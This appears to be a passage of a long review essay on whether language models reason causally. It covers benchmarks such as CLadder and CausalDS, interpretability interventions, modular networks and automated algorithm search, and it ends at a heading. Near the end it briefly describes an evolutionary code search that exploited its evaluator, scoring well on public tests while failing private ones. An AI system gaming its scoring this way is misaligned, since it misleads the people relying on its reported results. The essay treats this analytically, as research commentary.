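Language models can often identify what causes what, but they may be recalling the answer rather than working it out. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argued that they recall it. The paper investigated whether Pearl was right to dismiss large models on social media as "castles in the air".

Zečević and colleagues described this recall with two structural causal models. In the first, altitude affects temperature. The second is a "meta" model whose variables are statements about the first, such as "altitude affects temperature". A system that only reads the statements can learn what an intervention on altitude would do. Zečević and colleagues called this a loophole in the Causal Hierarchy Theorem. They conjectured that when a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is because the answer appeared in its training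 text and repeating it reduced the training error.

Proving the conjecture would require tracing the causal facts in the training text to their sources, showing that repeating them was the best way to reduce the error, and showing that models do repeat them. Zečević and colleagues thought the first two steps were nearly impossible and tested only the third. The same difficulty makes the conjecture hard to refute.

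Zečević and colleagues tested models on 20 questions such as "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 got 45% right, less than the 75% it would have scored by answering "yes" every time. After seeing a few worked examples, it got them all right. GPT-4 needed no examples, but they warned that an earlier version of the questions might have been in its training data.

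Six further questions involved invented things called quabs, blaongs and wahrgs, and GPT-4 answered all six correctly. It could not have recalled what quabs cause unless it had seen the questions before. A defender of the thesis could reply that it recalled a general rule, that a cause of a cause is also a cause. But most people would say that a student who learns a rule from a book and applies it correctly to unfamiliar cases is reasoning. The thesis is plausible for particular facts, but it is a much weaker claim if "fact" also covers rules of inference.

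Also in 2023, Emre Kıcıman and others reported high scores for language models on causal tasks. Their tests covered finding causal relationships, answering counterfactual questions and judging what caused an event, according to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026). High scores show that a model is useful, but on familiar causes a model could also score well by repeating its training text. To distinguish causal reasoning from repetition, a test has to use causes that no text describes.

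### Two tests meant to exclude recall

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and others released in 2023, contains about 10,000 yes-or-no questions from all three levels of the causal hierarchy. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) describes it, each question starts as a causal diagram of yes-or-no variables and a query about them. A program calculates the answer, and a template turns the problem into English. The text includes the facts needed to answer the question. In some versions the variables have nonsense names, and in others the effects contradict common sense, such as smoking preventing lung cancer.

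Here is an invented question of this type. The quality of the soil affects both whether a farmer uses fertiliser and whether the crop succeeds, and fertiliser also affects the crop. On poor soil, the crop succeeds 20% of the time without fertiliser and 30% with it. On good soil, it succeeds 70% of the time without fertiliser and 80% with it. Of all fields, 40% have good soil. Does using fertiliser increase the chance of success? Soil is a confounder, so the calculation has to weight both kinds of soil by their share of all fields:

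P(success | do(fertiliser)) = 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5

P(success | do(no fertiliser)) = 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.4

The answer is yes.

Corr2Cause, a second test, states which variables correlate and asks what follows about their causes. Suppose A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, and the question is whether A causes C. A and B would normally correlate if C caused both of them, or if one of them caused C and C caused the other. The only remaining possibility is that A and B each cause C, so the answer is yes. This reasoning assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that no effects exactly cancel out. These assumptions allow it to infer causes from correlations without contradicting the hierarchy theorem.

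Early models did badly on Corr2Cause. Researchers scored them by F1, which is high only if a model finds most of the true causal claims and rarely accepts false ones. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that the best of 17 models scored 33% and that GPT-4 scored lower. *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025) reports that some older models answered "no causation" almost every time.

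After training on Corr2Cause questions, the small language model RoBERTa scored 95%. But *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that RoBERTa's score fell to 55% when the questions were reworded, and that a trained version of GPT-3 fell from 86% to 47% when the variables were renamed. These models had largely learned the wording of the test. Two newer reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did better than conventional models in the same paper.

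### Shortcuts in CLadder

Reasoning models now score about 90% on CLadder. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on a sample of 100 questions, and DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini each scored about 92%. *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on 9,866 questions generated with CLadder's own program. It also tested a random forest, a simple method that combines the votes of many decision trees. The random forest received no causal diagram, only features such as question length, some of the probabilities, and whether words like "increase" appeared.

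| System | All questions | Collider questions | Counterfactuals without chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 56% | 52% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 63% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 92% | 59% | 89% |
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 95% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with reasoning | 94% | 70% | 93% |
| Random forest | 87% | 100% | 49% |

The random forest did well because CLadder's questions contain shortcuts. In the fertiliser example, comparing just the first two figures, 20% and 30%, gives the correct answer, yes. If fertiliser instead lowered the success rate on good soil from 80% to 60%, the overall chance of success would be 0.42 with fertiliser and 0.44 without it. The correct answer would then be no, but the shortcut would still give yes. CLadder's program evidently produces few questions where this shortcut fails, since two of the figures are almost always enough to answer questions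 of this type.

Clarke and colleagues also trained four small language models on CLadder's public questions. The models' scores started between 52% and 64%, and all passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. Because copies of CLadder are widespread online, Clarke and colleagues concluded that leading models had most likely seen some of them and learned the shortcuts in the questions.

One test deleted information that a causal reasoner should need. Removing the background conditions and the causal diagram lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. The models still scored between 61% and 71% when some or all of the probabilities were removed, which made the answer impossible to calculate.

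These deletions are weaker evidence than they seem. Without the sentence about soil in the fertiliser question, most readers would still guess from the remaining figures that soil matters. A reader with no figures at all could guess that fertiliser helps crops, and the questions in this experiment mostly followed common sense. Even a model that reasoned correctly whenever it had the facts would therefore score above 50% without them if it guessed well.

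The last two columns of the table also count against the idea that leading models just use the random forest's shortcuts. A typical collider question might concern a club that admits only people who are rich or famous, and whose rich members are less often famous. The question is whether wealth affects fame. In CLadder, the answer to questions of this form is always no, or always yes if the question is whether wealth does *not* affect fame. This is the easiest shortcut in the test, but GPT-5.6 Sol evidently had not learned it, since it got only 70% of these questions right.

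The opposite happened on counterfactual questions about worlds without chance. The random forest did no better than guessing, while the three reasoning models scored between 89% and 94%. The models may have used subtler shortcuts, but it is at least as plausible that they worked through the rules. A high overall score on CLadder therefore proves little, but success on the questions where the random forest failed is better evidence of reasoning.

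### Causal analysis with data and code

CLadder provides all the relevant probabilities, but an analyst usually has to estimate them from data, and sometimes has to conclude that the data cannot answer the question. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this. A program generates a new structural causal model, a table of data from it, and a story that describes the variables. The agent can write and run code but cannot access the internet. Because the program can produce new problems at any time, language models cannot have memorised them, though they could still learn patterns in how the program generates them.

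In one problem, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their land. Soil permeability, which nobody has measured, also affects their decision and directly affects erosion. The agent must either identify which variables not to adjust for when estimating the effect of irrigation on erosion, or say that the data cannot determine the effect.

Because the subsidy changes who irrigates without affecting erosion in any other way, it can help estimate the effect of irrigation, but at best only on farms where the subsidy changes the decision. Irrigation might have a different effect on farms that would irrigate anyway or never would. The right answer is therefore that the data cannot determine the average effect without further assumptions.

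Leban and colleagues tested 12 agents, all of which recovered the causal diagrams from the stories almost perfectly. The agents' most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be determined when it could not, usually because of a variable like the subsidy. Some models answered nearly every answerable question correctly but recognised only about half of the unanswerable ones.

GPT-6 Astra did best on questions with a definite right answer, including whether to answer at all. It got 96% of them right on an exam designed to resemble real research and 90% on a harder one. GPT-5.5 scored 81% and 69%, and the weakest model, Gemma 4 26B, scored 59% and 47%. Astra was worse at judging how uncertain its estimates were, and it came fourth overall on the harder exam largely because its ranges for numerical answers were poor.

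An agent can reason causally even when statistical software does the calculations. In the irrigation problem, a standard regression program would produce an estimate of irrigation's effect whether or not the estimate was misleading. The agent has to recognise that the unmeasured soil makes the estimate useless. A human statistician who uses a computer for the arithmetic still gets credit for that judgement. Shpitser objected to crediting a network with causal insight when people had designed the analysis around it, but here the network designs the analysis.

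The objection is stronger if the agent can also call a program that applies the do-calculus. The agent would then only have to extract the diagram from the story, which every model in *CausalDS* could already do, and the program would decide whether the data determined the effect. Together they could still answer causal questions, which is what matters to a user, but we could learn less from the score about what training had taught the network.

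### Comparisons with people

People would also fail a test of causal reasoning that required always following the mathematics. Suppose it rains on half of all days, a sprinkler runs on half of all days independently of the rain, and either is enough to wet the lawn. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, it must have rained. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was on, the chance that it rained is still 50%. Evidence for one cause should therefore reduce belief in the other, which psychologists call explaining away, and in this example the reduction is from 100% to 50%.

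*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models with 48 students who had answered questions of this kind. In one story, urbanisation and low interest in religion each make it easier for people to move up in society. The students and the models rated how likely one of these three conditions was, given information about the others.

The students explained away, but only weakly. When they knew only that one cause was present, they also wrongly rated the other as more likely, although the causes were supposed to be independent. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro showed this bias more strongly than the students did. They also failed to explain away, treating one cause as evidence for the other even when the effect was present. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus explained away more strongly than the students, and Claude came closest to treating the causes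 as independent.

Developers have since replaced all four models. In *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) gave the same questions to more than 20 models and found that most did not have the human biases. The models generally treated the causes as independent, though a minority treated them as linked, as people do. Most also explained away more strongly than the students, whose average difference was about 0.1.

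Some versions of the questions gave the variables random names such as "u8jzPde0Ig", so that a model could not use information about cities or religion from its training. Others inserted irrelevant sentences into the story. These weakened explaining away in many models, but prompting the models to reason step by step largely restored it.

It is hard to say how far people were wrong about explaining away, because the questions gave no probabilities. Suppose that something else, such as dew, wets the lawn on half of the days with neither rain nor sprinkler. If the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off, the chance of rain is now 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or 0.67, so the difference falls from 0.5 to 0.17. Dettki and her co-authors found that people's answers fit a belief in unmentioned causes, while most models treated the stated causes as nearly the only ones. Models may therefore do better than people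 on textbook problems and worse when the description leaves something out. The students' belief that independent causes tend to occur together is harder to defend.

Most models do not make these human mistakes, which a causal parrot trained on human writing might be expected to pick up. This suggests that the models do more than imitate how people usually judge causes. But they could have learned the correct pattern from probability textbooks, and the experiment cannot show whether they apply a general method or a rule for this one type of problem.

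### Testing the mechanism by swapping states

To find out how a network reaches an answer, researchers have to look inside it. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) sets out what it takes for a network to implement a particular computation. It treats both the computation and the network as causal models. The computation has a few variables, such as whether the first two shapes match, while the network has thousands or millions of numbers. The computation is a causal abstraction of the network if each of its variables corresponds to a group of those numbers, and changing the group affects the network's output in the same way that changing the variable affects the computation's output.

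One example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. An obvious procedure is to check whether each pair matches and then compare the two results.

Researchers test for this procedure by copying internal states from one run of the network to another. Suppose the network is given two circles followed by a circle and a star. The first pair matches and the second does not, so it correctly outputs "no". In a second run, it is given two circles followed by two stars. The researchers copy from the second run the part of the network's state that seems to record whether the second pair matches, and insert it into the first run. If the network uses the procedure, the first run should now output "yes", even though its input has not changed.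 They repeat the test with many inputs, and also copy the result for the first pair.

An earlier study by Geiger and others found that a network trained by ordinary gradient descent had learned this procedure, although some psychologists had argued that tasks like this require an architecture that works with symbols. The result for a pair was spread across many artificial neurons, and the researchers found it only after rotating the coordinates in which they described the network's state.

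The method would be meaningless without some limit on the translations it allows between a network and a computation. Sutter and others proved in 2025 that if these translations can be arbitrarily complicated, then under mild conditions any network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Geiger and colleagues suggest that simple translations, such as rotations, may be suitable because they are closer to how the network works. They also argue that an explanation should predict what a system will do next. For example, a child who really uses the procedure for comparing pairs should also succeed with pairs of arrows.

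The same approach could show whether a network has learned the sun model of the man who likes ice cream. The input would describe a dull day on which someone has forced him into shorts. If the network has learned the sun model, replacing its representation of the sun with the one from a sunny day should raise the predicted probability of ice cream from 0.2 to 0.8, and replacing its representation of shorts with one of trousers should change nothing. If it has learned that shorts cause ice cream, switching to trousers should lower the prediction.

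In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) used related methods on real causal questions. They tested models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion weights on 80 CLadder questions in which the stated facts contradict common sense. The models answered yes or no without reasoning first, and got between 35% and 53% right. But a simple classifier that read a model's internal state recovered the right answer at least 97% of the time.

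They then intervened on the internal state of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion weights. Deleting the direction that carried the answer removed 96% of the difference between the model's responses to pairs of questions with cause and effect reversed. Pushing the state along that direction did not reliably change the answers the model gave. Replacing the whole state in one layer with the state from a matching common-sense question corrected 57% of the wrong answers.

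These results show that a model can contain the right information and still answer wrongly, but they are much weaker evidence of causal reasoning. Even the smallest model's state contained the right answer, which suggests that finding it took little computation. If a question states that smoking prevents lung cancer, the model may only have to keep track of that statement. Copying a whole state also moves everything in it at once, so it can't show whether separate parts of the state represent the cause, the effect and a confounder, as a causal abstraction would require.

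The models in this experiment are also old. Clarke and colleagues gave similar questions to GPT-5.5, which reasoned before answering. It got 95% right when the effects contradicted common sense and 94% right on an ordinary set. The older models' tendency to revert to common sense was therefore not a permanent limit on language models. The result also counts against the claim that language models can only repeat causal facts, although GPT-5.5 may have seen these questions in training.

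### Which kinds of "genuine" models achieve

If correct answers at all three levels are enough for genuine causal reasoning, then recent reasoning models do it, at least on short problems that state the relevant facts. GPT-5.5 correctly answered more than 99% of CLadder's standard questions about the effect of a treatment, and between 90% and 94% of each of three types of counterfactual question. The shortcuts make these figures less impressive for some types of question, but not for the counterfactuals that the random forest failed on. By this standard, the models' clearest failing is that they answer questions that have no answer.

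It is less clear whether the answers stay right when conditions change. GPT-6 Astra's results on newly generated stories are good evidence that they can. But Clarke and colleagues found that deleting one word from "hard-working" reliably turned a right answer from GPT-5.2 into a wrong one. On an almost identical question with different names, the model was right only 8% of the time. GPT-5.2 got 75% of questions of this type right without reasoning first and 99% with it, so letting it reason probably removes much of this fragility.

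Clarke and colleagues' other main evidence is that every GPT model scored between 48% and 53% on CounterBench, a separate test of counterfactual reasoning. They took this as a sign that skill at CLadder does not carry over to other tests. But small models trained on CLadder scored between 59% and 72% on CounterBench, and the random forest scored 79%. If the GPT models had learned the same shortcuts, they should have done better than chance too. GPT-5.6 Sol also did no better than GPT-3.5, despite being far more capable at almost everything else. The prompt asked for one-word answers, which may have been part of the problem, so the test is worth repeating with a different prompt.

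The experiments on language models do not establish whether their internal processes mirror the causal structure of a problem. Ding and Zhang found answers inside the models but not the steps that led to them. In the puzzle about pairs, gradient descent produced a network whose parts match the steps of a procedure, so training by gradient descent does not rule this out in general. To show such a match for causal questions, researchers would have to find separate representations of the variables and show that swapping them has the right effects, including on problems not used to find the representations.

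Some sceptics would not accept even that. Zečević and colleagues suggest that by understanding we mean learning a fact from physical measurements rather than reading it in an article. If understanding depends on where knowledge came from, no test of a model's current abilities will show that it understands. But by this standard people don't understand most of the science they know either, because they learned it from books, as Evans did.

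Others distrust a system's answers because they want to know how it reached them. Swapping the network's internal states could persuade these sceptics, since the right set of swaps would affect a memorised list and a causal model differently. It could not persuade someone who rejects all behavioural evidence, because we still judge a swap by what the network does. That person would have the same problem with other people, whose causal reasoning we infer mostly from what they say and do. They could reply that other people have brains like their own, but then they are objecting to machines, and no causal test could resolve that objection.

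## Special architectures and automated search

If causal reasoning needs its own machinery, networks with that machinery built in should outperform general-purpose ones, at least when conditions change. Goyal, Lamb and colleagues built and tested such a network in *Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2019). Its design follows the view of Bengio and Schölkopf, who jointly supervised the work, that the world consists of mechanisms that mostly work independently.

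### A network made of separate modules

In an ordinary recurrent network, every part of the running state can affect every other part at each step. To model six unrelated processes separately, such a network would have to learn that five sixths of its internal connections should be exactly zero. Goyal and colleagues instead divided the state into modules, each with its own weights. The modules exchange information through attention, an operation also used in transformers, which gives each available source a weight and takes the weighted average. At every time step, a network with six modules does the following:

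1. Each module divides its attention between the current input and an empty one.
2. The modules that give the most weight to the real input become active, up to a fixed number such as four.
3. Each active module updates its own state, while the others keep theirs unchanged.
4. The active modules read from the states of all six.

If the network tracks two bouncing balls, for example, a separate module could track each ball, and the modules would need to share information only when the balls collide. The designers choose the number of modules and how many can be active at once. They don't supply a causal diagram, and training determines what each module does.

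The main tests changed the task after training. In one, the network had to read a short sequence, wait through blank steps and then repeat the sequence. After training with 50 blank steps, the modular network still copied perfectly with 200, whereas a transformer and several recurrent networks made errors. In another, networks learned to recognise handwritten digits by reading 14 × 14 pixel images one pixel at a time, and then had to read larger images.

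| Network | 16 × 16 pixels | 19 × 19 pixels | 24 × 24 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, 4 of 6 modules active | 90.0% | 73.4% | 38.1% |
| Modular, 5 of 6 active | 88.3% | 43.1% | 22.1% |
| Modular, all 6 active | 85.5% | 56.2% | 30.9% |
| Standard recurrent network | 84.5% | 52.2% | 21.9% |
| Transformer | 91.2% | 51.6% | 22.9% |

With four active modules, the network beat the transformer by 22 percentage points on the medium-sized images, but with five it did worse than the transformer at every size. The benefit therefore depended on somebody choosing the right number of active modules, although the number made no difference on the copying task.

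The modular design also beat a standard recurrent network at predicting the motion of more balls than it had trained on, at ignoring unfamiliar objects while fetching a particular one, and at the Atari games overall. Goyal and colleagues wrote that they were not trying to outperform highly optimised rivals. *Fast and Slow Learning of Recurrent Independent Mechanisms* (2021) added meta-learning to the design, so the modules adapt quickly to each new task while the attention weights change slowly across tasks.

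These results support the claim that a bias towards separate mechanisms can help under distribution shift. They are weaker evidence about causal reasoning, because neither of the tests that included a transformer had a confounder or a question about an intervention. The networks were also tiny, and each learned one narrow task. A modern transformer trains on images of many sizes, so a change of resolution would differ less from its training data. A fair comparison would give both designs the same varied data and the same training compute, at a much larger scale.

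### What is known about leading systems

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether any leading system of 2026 has a component built for causal reasoning. OpenAI withheld the architecture of GPT-4 in 2023, and outsiders have since had to judge its leading models largely by their behavior. GPT-6 Astra's high scores on newly generated causal problems are therefore good evidence that learned systems can solve such problems, but not good evidence that a plain transformer can.

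Open models are more informative because their architectures are public. DeepSeek-R1, which did about as well on CLadder as OpenAI's o3-mini, is a transformer trained first on text and then by reinforcement learning. None of its published components is specific to causal reasoning.

R1's design partly resembles the modular network. For each word or piece of a word, most of its layers use only eight of 256 small sub-networks, known as experts. DeepSeek did this to save computation. Unlike the modules, the experts do not keep separate running states, and the idea of combining experts goes back to the early 1990s, so its popularity is weak evidence about whether biases towards causal structure are useful.

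### A transformer that recovers a graph

Attention can also learn to represent a graph without being designed to. Nichani, Damian and Lee (2024), in *How Transformers Learn Causal Structure with Gradient Descent*, studied sequences of symbols in which each position depends on at most one earlier position, its parent. Every sequence has the same pattern of dependence but a different table of probabilities linking a parent's symbol to its child's. The last symbol is random, and the network has to predict what should follow it under that sequence's table.

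Suppose each even-numbered symbol in a sequence depends on the one before it, and the network reads A C B A A C C B A. The pairs are AC, BA, AC and CB. A was followed by C in both pairs that began with A, so the best guess for the next symbol is C. A network that counted every pair of neighbours would also include the fourth and fifth symbols, AA, although the fifth does not depend on the fourth.

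The trained transformers solved the task in two steps. The first layer copied each parent's symbol to its child's position, and its attention weights encoded which position depended on which. The second layer found the positions whose parent's symbol matched the last symbol and averaged the symbols there.

Nichani and colleagues proved that gradient descent produces this table in a simplified two-layer transformer. At each step, how much gradient descent increases an attention weight depends on how much information one symbol carries about another. Suppose there are two symbols, and the symbol at each position matches its parent, the one just before it, 90% of the time. It then matches its grandparent only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, so the weight on the parent grows fastest. The same holds for longer chains, because information cannot increase over more steps. In experiments, networks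 with several attention heads also learned graphs with two or three parents per position, using one head for each parent.

Here, a symbol's "cause" is only the earlier symbol that the computer used to generate it. The network does not have to work out which of two symbols caused the other, since a symbol can depend only on earlier ones, and its input includes every relevant variable. Under these conditions, the strongest association identifies the cause. Nichani and colleagues point out that gradient descent imitates a special case of the Chow–Liu algorithm, a statistical method from 1968.

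If the parent were hidden, the same process would learn the wrong structure. Two visible symbols that each copied a hidden one 90% of the time would match each other 82% of the time, and the network would learn to treat the earlier one as the parent of the later one. It is the same mistake as concluding that wearing shorts makes people eat ice cream, when hot weather causes both.

So the proof does not overcome the limit on passive data. It answers one doubt about local search, because in this task small improvements lead from a blank network to the correct graph. But the graph is fixed during training, and the network cannot discover a different one in a new sequence. Do-PFN, which learned from simulated interventions on many graphs, came closer to what Pearl means by causal inference.

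### Searching over architectures

People designed both of these networks, but neural architecture search automates part of that work. Engineers first define a search space by listing the types of layer a network may contain, their possible sizes and the allowed connections between them. A program then picks combinations, trains a network for each one and scores it. An evolutionary search makes small changes to the best designs so far, whereas a random search keeps picking new designs regardless of earlier scores.

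*AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) cites three studies from 2019 in which advanced search methods were often only slightly better than random search on the same space. It explains that experts had filled these spaces with good designs. If 5% of the designs in a space are nearly as good as the best one, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95^60) of including at least one of them, so a more advanced method can't do much better.

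The people who chose the layers deserve much of the credit for such a search. Better search spaces also greatly reduced the computation it needs. According to Real and colleagues, comparable experiments went from needing hundreds of graphics processors to just one in two years. But a search like this can only recombine the listed parts, so however long it runs, it will not find Goyal's network unless someone has listed a layer whose modules take turns being active.

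### Learning algorithms from school mathematics

Real and colleagues wanted to remove as much of this human influence as possible. Their building blocks were 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as addition, sine and multiplying a matrix by a vector. They left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. Each candidate was a short program with three parts: one set up its memory, one made predictions, and one changed the memory after each training example.

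In the main experiment, all the programs started empty. The computer repeatedly picked ten programs at random, copied the best one and usually changed the copy, for instance by inserting a random instruction. It then deleted the oldest program in the population. Thousands of processes ran in parallel and exchanged programs.

Good programs are extremely rare in such a space. Even for fitting a straight line, only about one program in ten million did better than a standard method, and for some other simple tasks as few as one in a trillion did. At 10,000 programs a second, a single processor core would take about three years to test a trillion. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on the straight-line task, and its advantage grew on harder tasks.

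The best-known result is that evolution rediscovered backpropagation, the method for calculating how each weight in a network affects its error. Real and colleagues generated training data with small neural networks and searched for programs that could reproduce the networks' behaviour. When they scored programs on a single task, evolution found a network with the right weights written into it. When they scored each program on many tasks (for example, 100), each task needed different weights, and evolution found a program that learned them by gradient descent. The search space for this experiment was much smaller than the full list of operations suggests, because they allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the length of each part of the program to match a known solution.

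The search over the larger space started from empty programs and used pairs of image categories. In 13 of 20 runs, it found a program that did better than a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs. The best program reached 84.1% on the final test, compared with 82.2% for the hand-designed network and 77.7% for a linear method. This program added noise to its inputs, multiplied input values together and combined its weights from different moments in training. All three steps resemble techniques that people had already invented.

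What the search found depended strongly on the tasks. When only 80 training examples were available, 8 of 30 runs produced programs that added noise inside the network, which helps to prevent memorisation, compared with none of 30 when there were 800 examples. In another test, where programs had to learn quickly, all 30 runs found the useful technique of making smaller changes as training goes on. Only 3 of 30 found it when there was more time. This gives some reason to hope that a search will find causal reasoning, provided that the tasks require it.

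The evolved programs performed far worse than the best networks of 2020. Searches have since produced learning methods that improve on the best ones designed by people.

### A learning rule found by machine

A reinforcement learning rule specifies how an agent changes in response to its experience. In most hand-written rules, the agent estimates how much reward will follow from each situation and corrects the estimate as rewards arrive. Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, investigated whether a machine could find alternatives to such basic ideas. As of 2022, searches that assumed little about the form of the rule still had not beaten hand-written rules.

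Oh, Farquhar and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature*, found a rule that did. They represented the rule as a neural network that takes in a record of an agent's actions, predictions and rewards, and outputs targets for the agent's behaviour and predictions. To find good weights for this network, they trained many agents at the same time in different games and used gradient descent to adjust the rule so that agents trained by it would earn more reward.

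The search used 57 Atari games to find the main version of the rule. This version surpassed every existing rule on those games and outperformed several leading algorithms on benchmarks not used in the search. Under the rule, agents made some predictions whose meaning nobody had specified. Oh and colleagues found that these predictions reflected features of the near future, such as large rewards and how varied the agent's choices would be.

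People still decided that an agent would make predictions and move them towards targets, and they wrote the algorithm that improved the rule. Within that framework, the search found what was worth predicting. The benchmarks measured game scores, so they do not show whether agents learn more about causes with the new rule than with the old ones.

### Evolution with a language model

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches over ordinary computer code (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025). A user supplies a starting program, which can be very crude, and an evaluator that automatically scores any new version. Language models read some of the earlier programs and their scores, then propose an edit. The system runs the edited program, scores it and stores it as a possible parent for later versions. In the original experiments, two Gemini 2.0 models proposed the edits.

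One task was to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with as few multiplications as possible. The standard method needs 64. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that needs 49, and AlphaEvolve found one that needs 48. On more than 50 mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%. It also found faster code for an operation used in training Gemini, which shortened the training by about 1%.

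Companies have since used AlphaEvolve to improve AI models directly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest transformers and also improved its quality. Google DeepMind has also used AlphaEvolve to search for learning algorithms. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that AlphaEvolve found a new variant of an established method for games with hidden information, and that its discoveries outperformed the leading alternatives.

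These searches still require a lot of human work. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies the evaluator, and that a poor evaluator can misdirect the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

Such a search may also invent less than it appears to. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four systems similar to AlphaEvolve. The most common type of edit adjusted numbers in an existing program. Changes to a program's structure were less common but more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, about 30% of the added lines were exact copies of lines deleted earlier.

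Pelleriti and colleagues then took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and tuned only their numbers, using 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program did at least as well as the best program from the full 100-step run. In one case, the full run reached a score of 0.521, while the tuned program reached 0.886. The later stages of these searches therefore mostly tuned numbers, and did so inefficiently, although the earlier stages had changed the programs' structure.

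### Byrnes's case for human designers

Steven Byrnes, who doubted that people are born with a special faculty for causation, also doubted that an automated search would design human-level AI. His 2021 essay, *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, argues against a scenario in which a search does most of the design work and produces an algorithm that the programmers do not understand and that can keep learning about the world without further searching. He did not object to automated tuning or architecture search, which he regarded as adjustments to a human design.

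He preferred to compare the human genome to the code engineers write, and learning within a lifetime to the training of a network. Engineers take the place of evolution in this comparison. People built flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics, not by breeding machines over many generations. Similarly, people had invented every well-known learning algorithm of the time.

Byrnes explained this by saying that automated design suits algorithms that are very complicated but need little computation to run. A program that recognises trucks has to allow for their many shapes and colours, but it can process thousands of images a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few simple principles, but a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks. If each candidate needed a month to build up its knowledge from scratch, a search that tested one at a time would get only 12 results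 a year. He expected programmers to study each result and look for improvements themselves.

He also thought that a machine-designed algorithm would run slowly. A search over the weights of a large network might find a way to sort a list, but the network would have to sort it by multiplying matrices. Ordinary code can use the chip's instructions for comparing numbers, and might be many times faster.

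The 2025 learning rule is a counterexample to the historical part of this argument. Byrnes had written that more radical attempts at meta-learning had not led to state-of-the-art results, but Oh's team has since achieved such a result. The team also had to study the rule afterwards to find out what its predictions meant, much like the puzzled programmers in the scenario Byrnes thought unlikely.

His point about time is somewhat weaker now, because Oh's team adjusted the rule repeatedly while each agent was still learning. That works if an improvement shows up early in an agent's training. A rule whose advantage appeared only after months of learning about the world would be much harder to find.

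The worry about slow code does not apply to AlphaEvolve, because a compiler can optimise its programs in the usual way, and many of its successes come from making code faster. AlphaEvolve also blurs the distinction between human design and automated search. Its edits come from language models that have learned from human engineering, so the process resembles an engineer reading the code, suggesting a change and testing it more than it resembles natural selection. If such systems eventually design a better learning algorithm, they will have used the method Byrnes expected humans to use.

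His overall prediction is still unsettled. People chose the form of Oh's rule, and AlphaEvolve's users choose its problems and evaluators, so neither search was as extensive as the evolution that produced the brain. Neither result is evidence about whether training can find causal reasoning within an existing architecture. If Byrnes is right about how people learn causes, engineers could write the learning algorithm and causal reasoning would still emerge without anyone designing it.

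### What a search can reach

A search cannot find a design outside its search space. The programs in *AutoML-Zero* processed one example at a time, so evolution could not discover batch normalisation, a standard technique that uses averages over many examples. The space also had no loops, so although it contained networks with many layers, the search would have had to discover each layer separately. Real and colleagues suggest that adding loops would make deeper networks easier to find.

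Even if the space contains the right design, the search needs a path of small improvements to reach it. Suppose a design needs ten particular instructions, and a random change supplies the next one with probability 1/1,000. If each instruction improves the score as soon as it appears, the search needs about 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 attempts. If the instructions help only in pairs, it needs about 5 × 1,000² = 5 million. If nothing improves until all ten are in place, it needs about 1,000^10 = 10^30, which is too many to run. The runs in *AutoML-Zero* succeeded because partly finished programs predicted better than chance.

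For causal reasoning, the size of the steps depends heavily on how the search scores its candidates. A search that compared Goyal's best modular network with the transformer would choose the transformer on 16 × 16 images (91.2% to 90.0%) but the modular network on 19 × 19 images (73.4% to 51.6%). If the evaluator never changes the conditions, a design that copes with change scores no higher for it, and the search may discard it long before it becomes useful.

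A search can also exploit its evaluator. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programming-contest programs on private tests that the search had not used. One program had improved on the public tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the private ones. This is much like causal confusion, with the public score as the misleading correlate.

A search can take larger steps when a language model writes the edits, because a single edit can add a complete procedure. A model trained on text about confounders could insert a whole correction for them, whereas random changes would have to assemble it line by line. Such a search might well produce a good causal reasoner, but the idea would have come from the people who wrote about confounders, so the result would not show that a search could find causal reasoning without their writing.

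## What compute estimates add

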